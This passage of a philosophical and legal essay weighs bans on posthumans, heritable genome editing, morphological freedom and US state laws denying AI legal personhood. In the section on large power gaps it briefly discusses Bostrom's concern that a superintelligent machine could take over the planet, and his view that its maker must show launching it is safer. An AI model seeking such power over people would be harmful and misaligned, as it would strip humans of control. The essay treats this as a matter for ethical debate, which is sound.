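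The first two premises require a large step from one altered gene to a new species. Annas and colleagues relied partly on the biologist Lee Silver, who predicted that parents competing to give their children advantages would eventually divide humanity into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". But edited people could have children with unedited people, and the changes would then mix through the population. A lasting split would require the two groups to stop having children together for a very long time, which is easier to imagine if they lived on distant space colonies than in the same city.

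The third premise can mean two things. If it means that only members of the human species have human rights, it fits badly with the treaty's preamble, which includes the concern that altered people might be "deprived of their human rights". Nobody can be deprived of rights they never had. More plausibly, it means that people find it easier to respect those they regard as fundamentally the same, and that a visible biological divide would make this harder. This prediction about prejudice may well be true, but governments don't normally respond to prejudice by preventing the births of its likely victims.

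### Bostrom's reply

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answered the prediction of violence. Bostrom wrote that every society is at risk of one group deciding to enslave or kill another, and that societies have built laws and institutions to prevent it. These institutions already protect people of very different strength, health and intelligence. For example, the tallest 90 per cent could in principle band together and enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. Bostrom also doubted that two separate camps would form, because he expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the range of unmodified people.

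His other main argument concerns dignity, a word he thought people often used in place of clear ideas. It can mean moral status, in particular an inalienable right to basic respect, or it can mean excellence of character. A posthuman could have dignity in either sense. On this view, dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origins.

Two better-known thinkers supply premises that the lawyers' argument lacks. One, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, thought that human equality depends on an essential quality that all humans share and nothing else has, which he called "Factor X". He warned that it would be dangerous for people to stop believing in it. Bostrom interprets him as fearing that infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements might be the first to lose protection. This fear doesn't depend on posthumans being violent. Bostrom replied that there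 is no fixed amount of moral status to share out. Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people, and he saw no reason why extending it further should take it from anyone else.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that even a single edited child, knowing that someone else had programmed their inherited features, might feel less free and might no longer stand as an equal to the people who made the choice. Bostrom answered that the child would have as much choice about how to live as if chance had selected the genes, and perhaps more if the changes made the child healthier. He added that forecasts in the 1970s of severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had proved entirely false. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because Habermas was concerned about parents choosing their child's traits, which IVF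 parents do not ordinarily do.

Bostrom would leave most decisions to individuals and parents, based on morphological freedom (the claimed right to change one's own body, or refuse to) and a matching freedom in reproduction. He wrote that a liberal democracy should normally interfere only when someone abuses these freedoms to harm another person. This conduct-based rule would make the treaty unnecessary in most cases.

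### When the gap in power is very large

Bostrom is right that law can protect people of unequal ability. But it does so only while nobody is strong enough to defeat the people who enforce it. A simple model shows when this stops being true. Suppose that each posthuman has the power of k ordinary people, that power simply adds up, and that everyone else unites against the posthumans. In a total population of P, a group of n posthumans is stronger than the rest if n × k > P − n, which means

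n > P/(k + 1).

If k is 2, the posthumans need more than a third of the population, and a conspiracy of that size would be hard to hide. If k is a million and P is 8 billion, about 8,000 of them are enough. Real power can't be added up this simply, and posthumans might disagree among themselves as much as anyone else. Still, the example of the tall majority depends on k being close to 1. Humans already live alongside other animals that are much weaker than they are, and treat most of them according to human purposes, which Annas and colleagues could cite as evidence for their view.

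Bostrom partly conceded the point. He considered a being so enhanced that it, or a small group like it, could take over the planet, and thought that superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. In his view, the creator of such a being would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations, and an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching the system was safer than the alternative. He therefore also put the burden of proof on the maker in extreme cases. His rule is narrower and better aimed than the treaty's because it depends on how powerful the being is, while the treaty covers any inheritable change.

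He didn't say who would judge the programmer's case, or what should happen if the judge was wrong. A duty that applies at creation also does little to control what the being later becomes. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, James Hughes asked whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for "mere humans". Hughes, who supports enhancement, thought that limits on how people could change themselves would be needed to preserve the capacity for solidarity. Bostrom's conduct-based rule doesn't easily cover this case because removing one's own sympathy harms nobody at the time.

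### What became law

No country has adopted the species treaty. The closest provision in force is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, which binds only countries that have ratified it. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It would therefore allow a gene therapy that accidentally altered an adult patient's sperm, but not the repair of the same gene in an embryo that will become a child, even though the repair might be a smaller and better understood change.

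In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a ban limited to reproductive cloning, the kind meant to produce a child. They left inheritable genetic changes and research cloning, which makes embryos only for study, for a later round. About 80 countries attended the first meeting in February 2002, and almost all supported the ban, but the United States would back a treaty only if it also outlawed research cloning. On 6 November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the matter until late 2005, with 15 countries abstaining and 17 absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead of a treaty.

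Nearly every government at the talks opposed cloning babies, but they failed to ban it because they couldn't agree about a related case. The talks never reached inheritable changes. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that as of June 2026 there was still no comprehensive global treaty on genome editing, and that international rules consisted mainly of guidance that countries could ignore.

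National law is much stricter. The best count comes from a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, Timothy Krahn and two members of the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. The Center's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that 75 of 106 countries prohibited it, 70 of them outright and five with possible exceptions. The other 31 did not prohibit it, but none expressly permitted it.

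Even strict bans have had problems with definitions. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 allowed only approved activities with embryos, and lawmakers assumed that this ruled out cloning. In November 2001 a High Court judge decided, with some reluctance, that it did not, because the Act defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. Parliament passed a new law two weeks later, and a higher court then decided that the old one had covered clones. Spain and two Australian states had banned the creation of an "identical" human being, but a clone usually isn't quite identical because it gets its mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the total, from the woman who supplied the egg. Courts and parliaments can fix mistakes like these in weeks or months.

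Japan has recently moved from guidelines to law. In 2020, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* listed Japan, China, India and Ireland as countries that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. On 17 July 2026, Japan's parliament made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in the womb of a human or an animal. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, which an older definition might have missed. Basic research can continue, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or stop the work.

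Rules like Japan's follow the one known case of edited babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the CCR5 gene in embryos to protect the children from their father's HIV, and that babies had been born. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the worldwide condemnation that followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the state took no action against the children. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Several leading Chinese ethicists called for better regulation and monitoring, and for measures to prevent discrimination. A shield that attacked altered people on sight would carry out the pre-emptive killing that Annas and colleagues feared.

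### Embryo-editing companies and the ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025 three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They said in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that nobody can yet make it safe, that there is no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacks the regulations and ethical agreement to proceed. They wanted stronger legal bans and limits on access to equipment and materials.

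The three bodies have a commercial interest because their members develop somatic therapies, which change a patient's cells without affecting later generations. They openly worry that a scandal over edited babies would damage public trust in the whole field. This interest is a reason to look harder at their claim that there is no medical need for inheritable changes, since somatic therapy is the main alternative they offer. It doesn't make them wrong about safety, on which they have more expertise than almost anyone.

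Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. But if both parents have sickle cell disease, all their embryos will have it too. Annas and colleagues discussed such couples when they considered whether a ban would violate the US Constitution. They argued that editing might fail or harm the child, which is an objection about safety. The couple could also have a child and treat the disease after birth. The need for heritable editing is therefore small, though probably not zero.

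Several companies disagree with the moratorium. In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, according to the science magazine Undark (2026). Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. In September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

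Neither remaining company can run a trial in the United States, because Congress renews a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing such trials. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. This supports the sixth premise of the treaty argument, that national bans push the work to other countries.

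The companies' aims also bear on the first premise. Preventive and Origin Genomics both say they want to prevent disease. The radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio had talked of going further. Asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, Tie answered, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that", in an interview reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. A founder who won't rule out enhancement is some evidence for the first step of the slope that Annas and colleagues described, but hardly evidence that it would lead to a new species.

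### Which objections could evidence remove?

Some objections to heritable editing concern safety, and laboratory evidence could resolve them. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism, or may change DNA in the wrong place. Laboratories can measure both problems, and the results are changing. In June 2026, *The New York Times* reported, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that scientists at Columbia University had edited early human embryos with unprecedented accuracy. The same month, *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in embryos and created others.

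The three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and set a standard that requires safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. Rhesus macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so a ten-year moratorium would cover only two or three generations and could expire just as the first adequate results came in.

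They also wrote that ethical and governance concerns would remain even after such data existed. Evidence can settle some of these concerns, for example by showing whether regulators can keep clinics from selling enhancements. But evidence alone can't produce the "global ethical consensus" whose absence ISCT (2025) gave as a reason for the moratorium. If the ban lasts until everyone agrees, a small minority can keep it in place forever.

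The argument for preserving the species is even harder to rebut with evidence. No experiment on embryos or monkeys could disprove the claim that altering the human essence is wrong in itself. The prediction of violence is at least a factual claim, but, as with mirror bacteria, testing it directly would require making what the ban forbids.

Good safety results would make the species argument stronger. Annas and colleagues wrote that if attempts to make "better" children failed, that would end the matter, and that the danger would come from success. Failed attempts would injure children without producing a new species, but a reliable method would spread, and people could use it for larger changes. People who oppose editing because it is dangerous should therefore welcome an accurate method, but it should alarm those who want to preserve the species.

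People who hold both objections can easily switch from one to the other. Bostrom complained that opponents of enhancement rarely state their opposition to posthumans as a premise, and so apply a double standard to particular cases. He observed that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that the child might one day feel programmed. His complaint doesn't apply to Annas and colleagues, who said plainly what they feared, but it better fits campaigners who ask for safety data and, once they have it, find another reason to refuse.

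The reason for a ban also determines how it should end. In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a legal ban on reproductive cloning, with a review within five years. It would reconsider the ban only if new evidence suggested that cloning was likely to be safe and effective, and if a broad national discussion favoured a change. These conditions are demanding but achievable. The species treaty has no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting its ban. Annas and colleagues did allow that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, so even they did not think the species must stay as it is whatever the consequences.

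## What does morphological freedom protect, and where does it end?

Bostrom would have replaced the species treaty with a presumption in favour of morphological freedom. If people have this right over their own bodies, anyone who wants to ban modified humans as a kind must justify overriding it. But the right most clearly covers adults who choose what happens to them, whereas children, copied minds and artificial beings don't choose to be what they are.

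By 1993, the philosopher Max More was using the term "morphological freedom" to mean an ability to alter one's bodily form. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, his later introduction to the movement that hopes to overcome human limits with technology, traces the term to an article he published that year in the Extropy Institute's magazine *Extropy*. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who later worked at Oxford, redefined it as a moral right.

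### Sandberg's derivation

Sandberg derived the right from more familiar ones in *Morphological Freedom* (2001), a talk he published as a book chapter in 2013. He started with the right to life, which forbids others to stop someone from surviving, and the right to seek happiness, without which there would be little point in living freely. Both require freedom of action, because people have to act to stay alive and they disagree about what happiness is and how to get it. Freedom of action requires control of one's own body, since anyone who can threaten a person's body can dictate what that person does. Happiness may depend on a bodily change, such as dyeing one's hair or changing sex, so control of the body has to include the freedom to modify it. Sandberg applied the same reasoning to the brain, arguing that a rule against altering brains would keep people from mental states they could otherwise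 have reached.

The last step in Sandberg's argument is the easiest to dispute. Someone can believe that nobody may drug another person and still think the state may restrict which drugs people take themselves. Sandberg would answer that happiness is too personal for anyone else to judge. This is persuasive when someone's body makes their whole life miserable, and less so when they want a change on a whim. But to separate the two cases, the state would have to make the kind of judgment about people's happiness that he objected to.

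The right is negative, meaning it forbids interference but obliges nobody to help. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to pay for it or approve. The right also protects people who want to stay as they are, and Sandberg thought this might be the best reason to accept it. He imagined a health official who realises that curing disabled people would cost less than supporting them. Many disabled people would gladly accept a cure, but others have built their lives around the bodies they have and would see a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. They need a right to have an unusual body as well as a law against forced treatment, because under that law alone the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and wasteful.

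Sandberg also argued that people who choose badly for their own bodies mostly harm themselves, while a government that chooses badly harms everyone it rules. He wrote that governments and large organisations have always committed the worst abuses of biomedicine.

The American writer Dale Carrico adopted the term but changed its meaning. In *Morphological Freedom and the Conservatism of "Recovery"*, he wanted the standard to be the meaningful consent of one's peers, including peers whose choices one finds morally alien. He thought that consent needs more than the absence of force. If a poor person signs a form selling the use of their body to a drug company, Carrico would ask whether they had trustworthy information, health care and enough income to refuse. A government would therefore have to do much more under his version than under Sandberg's. He also suspected that Sandberg's version was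 biased towards intervention, which might narrow the range of lives that people feel free to lead.

### What limits the right?

Sandberg's *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* (2017) describes the right in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, as a liberty (a person has no duty to leave their body alone) combined with a claim (other people have a duty not to interfere). It adds that a person's other moral duties limit the liberty. This position is easier to defend than the one in his earlier talk, which held that no social circumstances could ever justify overruling the right. A right derived from the right to life can hardly be more absolute than the right to life itself, and most people accept that the right to life has exceptions, such as when a victim kills an attacker in self-defence.

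Sandberg looked for the limits of this right using the philosopher Patrick Hopkins's account of what might ground it. If the right rests on autonomy, it excludes changes that destroy the ability to choose, such as an implant that makes its owner obey orders. If it rests on a person's interests, it excludes changes that defeat them, so it would hardly ever cover someone who wanted to lower their own intelligence permanently. The third possible ground is human nature. Transhumanists often say its core is changing oneself, in which case the one thing a person may not give up is the capacity for further change.

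Another argument for the right is that people need to explore. Bodies are too complex for anyone to predict fully what a change will do, and some benefits may be visible only to a person who has already made the change. Sandberg compared this to John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", whose results help everyone who comes later, and suggested that the experimenters might owe society a record of what happened. Bostrom argued more broadly that present human lives are a tiny part of the possible ones, and that some of the others may be extremely valuable. Both versions support broad permission for experiments whose failures stay small, but they give little support to an experiment that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

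Some thinkers go further and suppose humanity has a duty to become posthuman. Sandberg pointed out that this would undermine the freedom he was defending. People would need to know which direction was right before they changed, because a change in the wrong direction would be bad even if each person had sensible reasons for it. Such changes would become impermissible, and a person who preferred to stay human would be failing the species. Anyone who accepts such a duty therefore has reason to proceed slowly, and can't also claim an open-ended right to do as they like.

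The 2001 talk set aside deliberate changes to the brain's systems of motivation, so it didn't address Hughes's worry about posthumans who remove their fellow-feeling for ordinary people. A survey of students that Sandberg cited in the later essay offers some indirect reassurance. Between 35 and 54 per cent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, memory or wakefulness, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. People seem reluctant to alter what they see as central to themselves. But the survey asked about increasing empathy, not reducing it, and even a small minority without any could cause trouble.

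### Five cases

Todd Huffman implanted a magnet in one of his fingertips and found that he could feel the magnetic fields around motors and live cables. Neil Harbisson, who is colour-blind, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into tones. Self-ownership covers both, since each is an adult who chose the device for himself and neither device hurts anyone. A ban on cyborgs would forbid Huffman's magnet but allow a handheld meter that detects the same fields. A critic could still ask whether people who alter themselves this way are thinking clearly. Sandberg proposed asking whether they would welcome a doctor who could do the procedure painlessly. Someone who wanted a new sense would be delighted, while someone who mainly wanted pain or attention would lose interest.

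Now suppose that an adult has an implant that lets them break into the computers of any power station. They have done no harm so far. The Transhumanist Bill of Rights, a manifesto that Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, quotes, allows people to do whatever they want with their bodies "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". Read literally, this would protect the owner of the implant until the lights went out. Sandberg's argument about mistakes gives a better answer. It favours individual choice because an individual's errors usually stay small, and this person's errors would not. If 10,000 people had the implant and each had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be

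1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

A government could reasonably require a licence for the implant, restrict its functions or forbid it, just as it could for a laptop with the same power. Such rules are compatible with morphological freedom if they target the power and apply equally to the laptop. But while police can confiscate a laptop, removing an implant requires surgery and may take away something its owner has come to regard as part of themselves. The engineer Kevin Warwick reported feeling a loss after having a simple transponder chip removed. Blocking the dangerous function would therefore be a better first step than removing the device.

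The third case is a parent who alters a child. Sloat says that morphological freedom at its purest includes the choice of reproductive technologies, but Sandberg's derivation doesn't cover altering a child, because the body isn't the parent's and his talk deals only with consenting adults. K. Lindsey Chambers goes further in *Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence* (2026), arguing that choosing another person's traits without their consent violates their autonomy. Other philosophers had argued that respect for autonomy supports enhancing a future child's intelligence, because a cleverer person can govern their own life better. She replies that this confuses autonomy with well-being, and that a genetic enhancement might make the child's life go better but cannot make the child more autonomous.

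This is a good reason to deny that parents can appeal to the child's autonomy, but it may rule out too much. Parents routinely consent to surgery for infants, and surgeons sometimes operate on a fetus, which Sandberg thought could change the future person far more than the genetic methods of 2001. If control without consent is the problem, it is hard to see why curing a disease before birth would be acceptable. A defender of Chambers could say that a cure serves interests any child would have, but then the argument depends on interests as well as consent. Either way, the answer depends on a view of what parents owe children. Once the child can make choices, self-ownership matters again and protects the child. An altered adult has the same right as anyone else to refuse further changes, including a treatment to make them normal.

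Suppose next that someone has their brain scanned and emulated, and the emulation then copies itself. If the person survives the scan as the emulation, they have drastically changed their own body, and morphological freedom may cover that. If they don't, they have died and created somebody else with their memories. A freedom to change oneself cannot by itself justify creating another person.

Copying raises this problem even if the person did survive. There are now two minds that can each suffer, own property and disagree with the other. Consent counts for more here than with a child, because both remember agreeing. But suppose the emulation agreed beforehand that one of the two would work for a week without pay and then be deleted. The one chosen for this could fairly object that an earlier decision isn't enough to justify deleting them. Sandberg considered a related puzzle in a blog post,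 *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*. If one cyborg gives another an arm, both remain who they were, but if she gives away part of her brain, both may become new agents. He suggested that rights belong to anyone who is a person, whether or not they are the same person as before. This would protect every copy, but it doesn't determine how many copies someone may make, and large-scale copying has its own risks.

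The last case is an artificial mind that engineers design from nothing. It has no earlier self who could have chosen its design, so self-ownership gives its makers no right to create it. What other people owe it once it exists depends on its moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines moral standing as counting morally in one's own right, and moral status as how much a being's interests count compared with those of others. If sentience is what matters, a chicken and a human both have standing, though most people would give the human a higher status. Destroying a new mind with either standing or personhood would need a justification, but a theory of self-ownership can't determine whether a particular machine has either.

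Sandberg himself thought that a moral agent has rights whatever it is made of. He thought that basing rights on descent from humans was "ripe for abuse", and he wanted a rule that could also cover brain emulations and aliens. The danger of a mental capacity test is that some humans might fail it. He replied that people who can't exercise every right still keep the protective ones. A young child can't make contracts, for example, but every adult has a duty not to abuse that child.

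In the last three cases, morphological freedom protects the would-be maker much less than it protects the being they create. A government could ban the creation of altered children or artificial minds without infringing anyone's right to modify their own body, though it might infringe some other right. A ban on the existence of those already created would be much harder to justify.

### Objections

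Sloat objects that a person's body isn't only their own, because changes to it can affect future generations. She quotes the biologist Eric Lander, who wrote that researchers "remain terrible at predicting the consequences of even simple genetic modifications in mice." Her objection succeeds for heritable changes, because Sandberg's derivation doesn't cover them. It doesn't apply to Huffman's magnet, which his children won't inherit. Sandberg also accepted that people who modify themselves shouldn't unduly push the costs onto everyone else, which leaves room for taxes, insurance rules and safety standards.

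Competition is a more serious difficulty because it can make the right to stay unmodified worthless without anyone using force. Suppose an enhancement sets its user back c in money and health, but wins them g from a rival who lacks it. If g is greater than c, each of two rivals does better by enhancing, whatever the other does. So both enhance, and each ends up worse off by c with no advantage over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this pressure in sport and in the armed forces, where comrades in elite units may treat a soldier's refusal as a lack of commitment.

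Sandberg expected tolerance to solve much of this, because he thought that societies which value diversity would always have people who refuse to follow the crowd, and would admire them for it. This may be true of tattoos, but it is hard to believe of a job that requires a memory implant. His claim that prices fall quickly does not help, since a cheaper enhancement increases the pressure to use it. A better reply is that rules can be limited to the setting where people compete. A sports federation can forbid a drug in competition, and an employment law can forbid employers to demand implants, without making anyone's body illegal. Some enhancements also put no pressure on others. If one person becomes resistant to a disease, their neighbours lose nothing and may be safer.

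Some disability scholars, including Hall (2019) in *New Chapter Published*, argue that the case for radical enhancement relies on denigrating disabled bodies. Some supporters do invite this criticism. *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments* quotes Hugh Herr, an amputee who helps lead a bionics centre at MIT, as wanting a future in which disability is "no longer a common life experience". Sandberg replied that a freedom to choose one's body has to allow for many kinds of body, because no single body can be best in every respect. This answers the charge against morphological freedom itself, but it doesn't excuse supporters who talk as though everyone ought to want the same improvements.

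Gregor Wolbring objected that a merely negative right leaves people behind. A deaf woman who wants an implant but can't afford one gets nothing from a rule that nobody may stop her. In *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability* (2010), Heather Bradshaw and Ruud ter Meulen compared Sandberg's and Hughes's positions on whether disabled people are obliged to enhance themselves. They distinguished society's responsibility for impairments from its responsibility not to abandon disadvantaged people. The distinction is useful because a society can pay for wheelchairs, ramps and optional implants without deciding that everyone who uses them needs fixing.

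Wolf Schweitzer, who blogs about living with an arm prosthesis, discussed the paper in terms of two dangers. Society may abandon people if it only stays out of the way, and it may oppress them if it decides what is good for them. He thought a choice is fully a person's own only if they can refuse the technology or remove it later. He compared a prosthetic socket, which comes off in seconds, with a bolt fixed into the bone. The bolt frees its user from the socket but leaves a permanent open wound and makes them dependent on one surgical team. On this view, the company that sells an implant can restrict a person's freedom as effectively as a government can.

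People who believe that nature has purposes will reject the right at an earlier point. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2026) explains that for Aristotle and the Stoics, a thing's nature directs it towards its proper good, so replacing human nature with something supposedly better would be wrong. Sandberg answered that the urge to remake oneself is part of human nature in every known culture. A follower of Aristotle could fairly respond that learning the violin develops a human nature, while becoming a different sort of being abandons it. The dispute depends on whether natures have purposes. If a state's citizens disagree about that, the state would be taking sides by banning modified people on this ground.

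### Neurotechnology rules since 2025

The right to leave one's brain alone has recently received more official support than the right to change it. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on devices that measure or stimulate the nervous system. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, it gives guidance on mental privacy, consent, child protection and the use of such devices outside clinics. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the Recommendation urges governments to prevent misuse at work and warns about products that can influence behaviour or create dependency.

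These measures address some of the pressures that a negative right protects against poorly, particularly pressure from employers. They also apply to how people use a device, whatever kind of body it is in. But Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the Recommendation isn't legally binding. Encouraging fair access to therapy also doesn't amount to recognising Huffman's right to a magnet with no therapeutic purpose.

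### What would a shield owe a modified person?

If morphological freedom is a right, a shield could act against a modified person only if that person were shown to be dangerous, not just different. A fair test is whether the shield would also act against an unmodified person who had the same ability through a tool. If it would act against someone with an implant but not against someone who can do the same thing with a laptop, it is responding to the person's body rather than to any danger.

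A scanner that checked only for modifications would also struggle to identify the people it was meant to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that no technology is an enhancement in itself. The same ankle operation treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one who wants to win. The entry also raises the question of whether engineers should design powered wheelchairs to stop at the distance where a walking person would tire, so that their users don't exceed the human norm. A shield that strictly enforced that norm would require this limit.

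Even a real danger wouldn't justify every response. The draft Cyborg Bill of Rights that Sandberg reviewed would protect people from having their bodies searched, switched off or dismantled without due process. Sandberg finds some precedent for this in existing law: American courts have generally refused to let police extract a bullet from someone's body as evidence, although police have obtained the data from a suspect's pacemaker. A shield could similarly begin by blocking a dangerous signal and leave the implant in place. If there was no time for a hearing, the shield could act first and let the person contest the decision afterwards, but only if its action was reversible, because a hearing couldn't undo killing someone or removing part of their brain.

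Sandberg also observed that a person who discriminates against someone because of race is guilty even if they are mistaken about the victim's race. The same reasoning applies to a shield that attacks a patient because it misidentifies a pacemaker as a forbidden implant. Its operators might apologise for the error and promise a better scanner, but if the patient had done nothing dangerous, the attack would have been just as wrong if the implant really had been forbidden.

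## On what grounds are digital minds excluded or banned in advance?

Morphological freedom does not include a right to make an artificial mind, but the lack of that right is not alone a reason to forbid making one. People who want to exclude digital minds in advance argue that giving machines rights would let humans escape blame, that digital minds might suffer, or that they would endanger everyone else. Four American states have already denied AI systems legal personhood, although stopping humans from escaping blame was not the main reason for the earliest of these laws.

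### Four laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons. Companies are juristic persons, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued but can't vote. No American state treats an AI system as either. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons, and four states have enacted them.

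Idaho passed the first of these laws against AI personhood in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Its supporters mainly opposed legal rights for animals and for parts of nature such as rivers, and AI was a minor concern. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes such laws as a backlash against movements to extend legal personhood, and expects more of them. North Dakota followed in April 2023. Utah's law passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6 (KSL, *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*), and took effect in May 2024. Tennessee's became law in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person".

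Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and local governments from granting or recognising personhood in 11 categories, which include AI, land, weather and plants. The last category is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and the law defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, so the clause would exclude a biological posthuman species if one ever arose, though the drafters were probably thinking of fungi. The law doesn't define AI, so it is unclear whether an emulated human brain would count as AI. Tennessee's law would clearly deny the emulation personhood because it would be a software program.

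A more ambitious bill, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, sponsored by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". AI systems could not be considered conscious or self-aware, marry a human or another AI system, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. They also could not be held liable for anything. The owner or user who directed a system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers could also be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone from liability. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* uses much the same language.

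The Ohio bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". The emulation would fall under this definition even if it remembered growing up in Cleveland. The state would not recognise its marriage, and its savings would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. In *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, Alexander and Simon (2025) describe a problem that could arise sooner. A brain implant that uses AI to restore memory to someone with Alzheimer's disease might also meet the definition, and they ask whether the patient could still marry. A court would probably say yes, because the implant is not the patient, but the answer becomes less clear as the implant does more of the thinking.

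Ohio's bill had hearings in October and November 2025, but it was still in a House committee in April 2026 and was not among the enacted laws that AI Frontiers listed in September. Oklahoma came closer to enacting a personhood ban. Its House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but the Senate never held a final vote, and BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) marks the bill as dead from 14 May. The idea isn't confined to one party. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, was introducing a ban in Kentucky.

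### The sponsors' reasons

Sponsors of the recent bills often cite accountability. Claggett wanted to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, in the words of News From The States' *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. Cody Maynard said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that the Oklahoma bill he sponsored would stop people from using AI to avoid accountability.

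One reasonable worry is that developers could use AI personhood to avoid liability. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the law professor Sital Kalantry explains that a developer might set up an AI system as a separate legal person with very little money. Someone injured by the system could then sue only the system and would recover almost nothing, while the developer kept its profits. Courts can sometimes reach the assets of a company's owners, but they seldom do. Kalantry therefore opposes AI personhood for now, even though she thinks the state laws banning it rest on bad reasoning.

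But a legislature can stop defendants from blaming an AI without deciding what AI is. A California law bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This is a conduct-based rule, since it forbids a particular defence and leaves open whether the machine is a person, a product or a mind. Liability also doesn't require declaring AI nonsentient, just as dog owners can be liable for bites although hardly anyone doubts that dogs have feelings.

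Child safety is a weaker reason. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited deaths linked to AI companions, along with robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of the fullest study of these bills, finds their connection with child safety particularly tenuous. Denying chatbots legal status doesn't keep lonely teenagers from becoming attached to them. Limiting children's access would address the problem more directly.

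The religious argument rests on beliefs about God and human nature, not on predictions about what personhood would cause. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett appealed to *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made humans alone in his image. Maynard cited the Declaration of Independence for the view that rights come from a Creator. Ehrett (2026) gives a scholarly version in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, in which the American idea of natural rights grew out of beliefs about the created nature of human beings. On this view, nothing a machine did and nothing discovered about it would be grounds for ending the ban.

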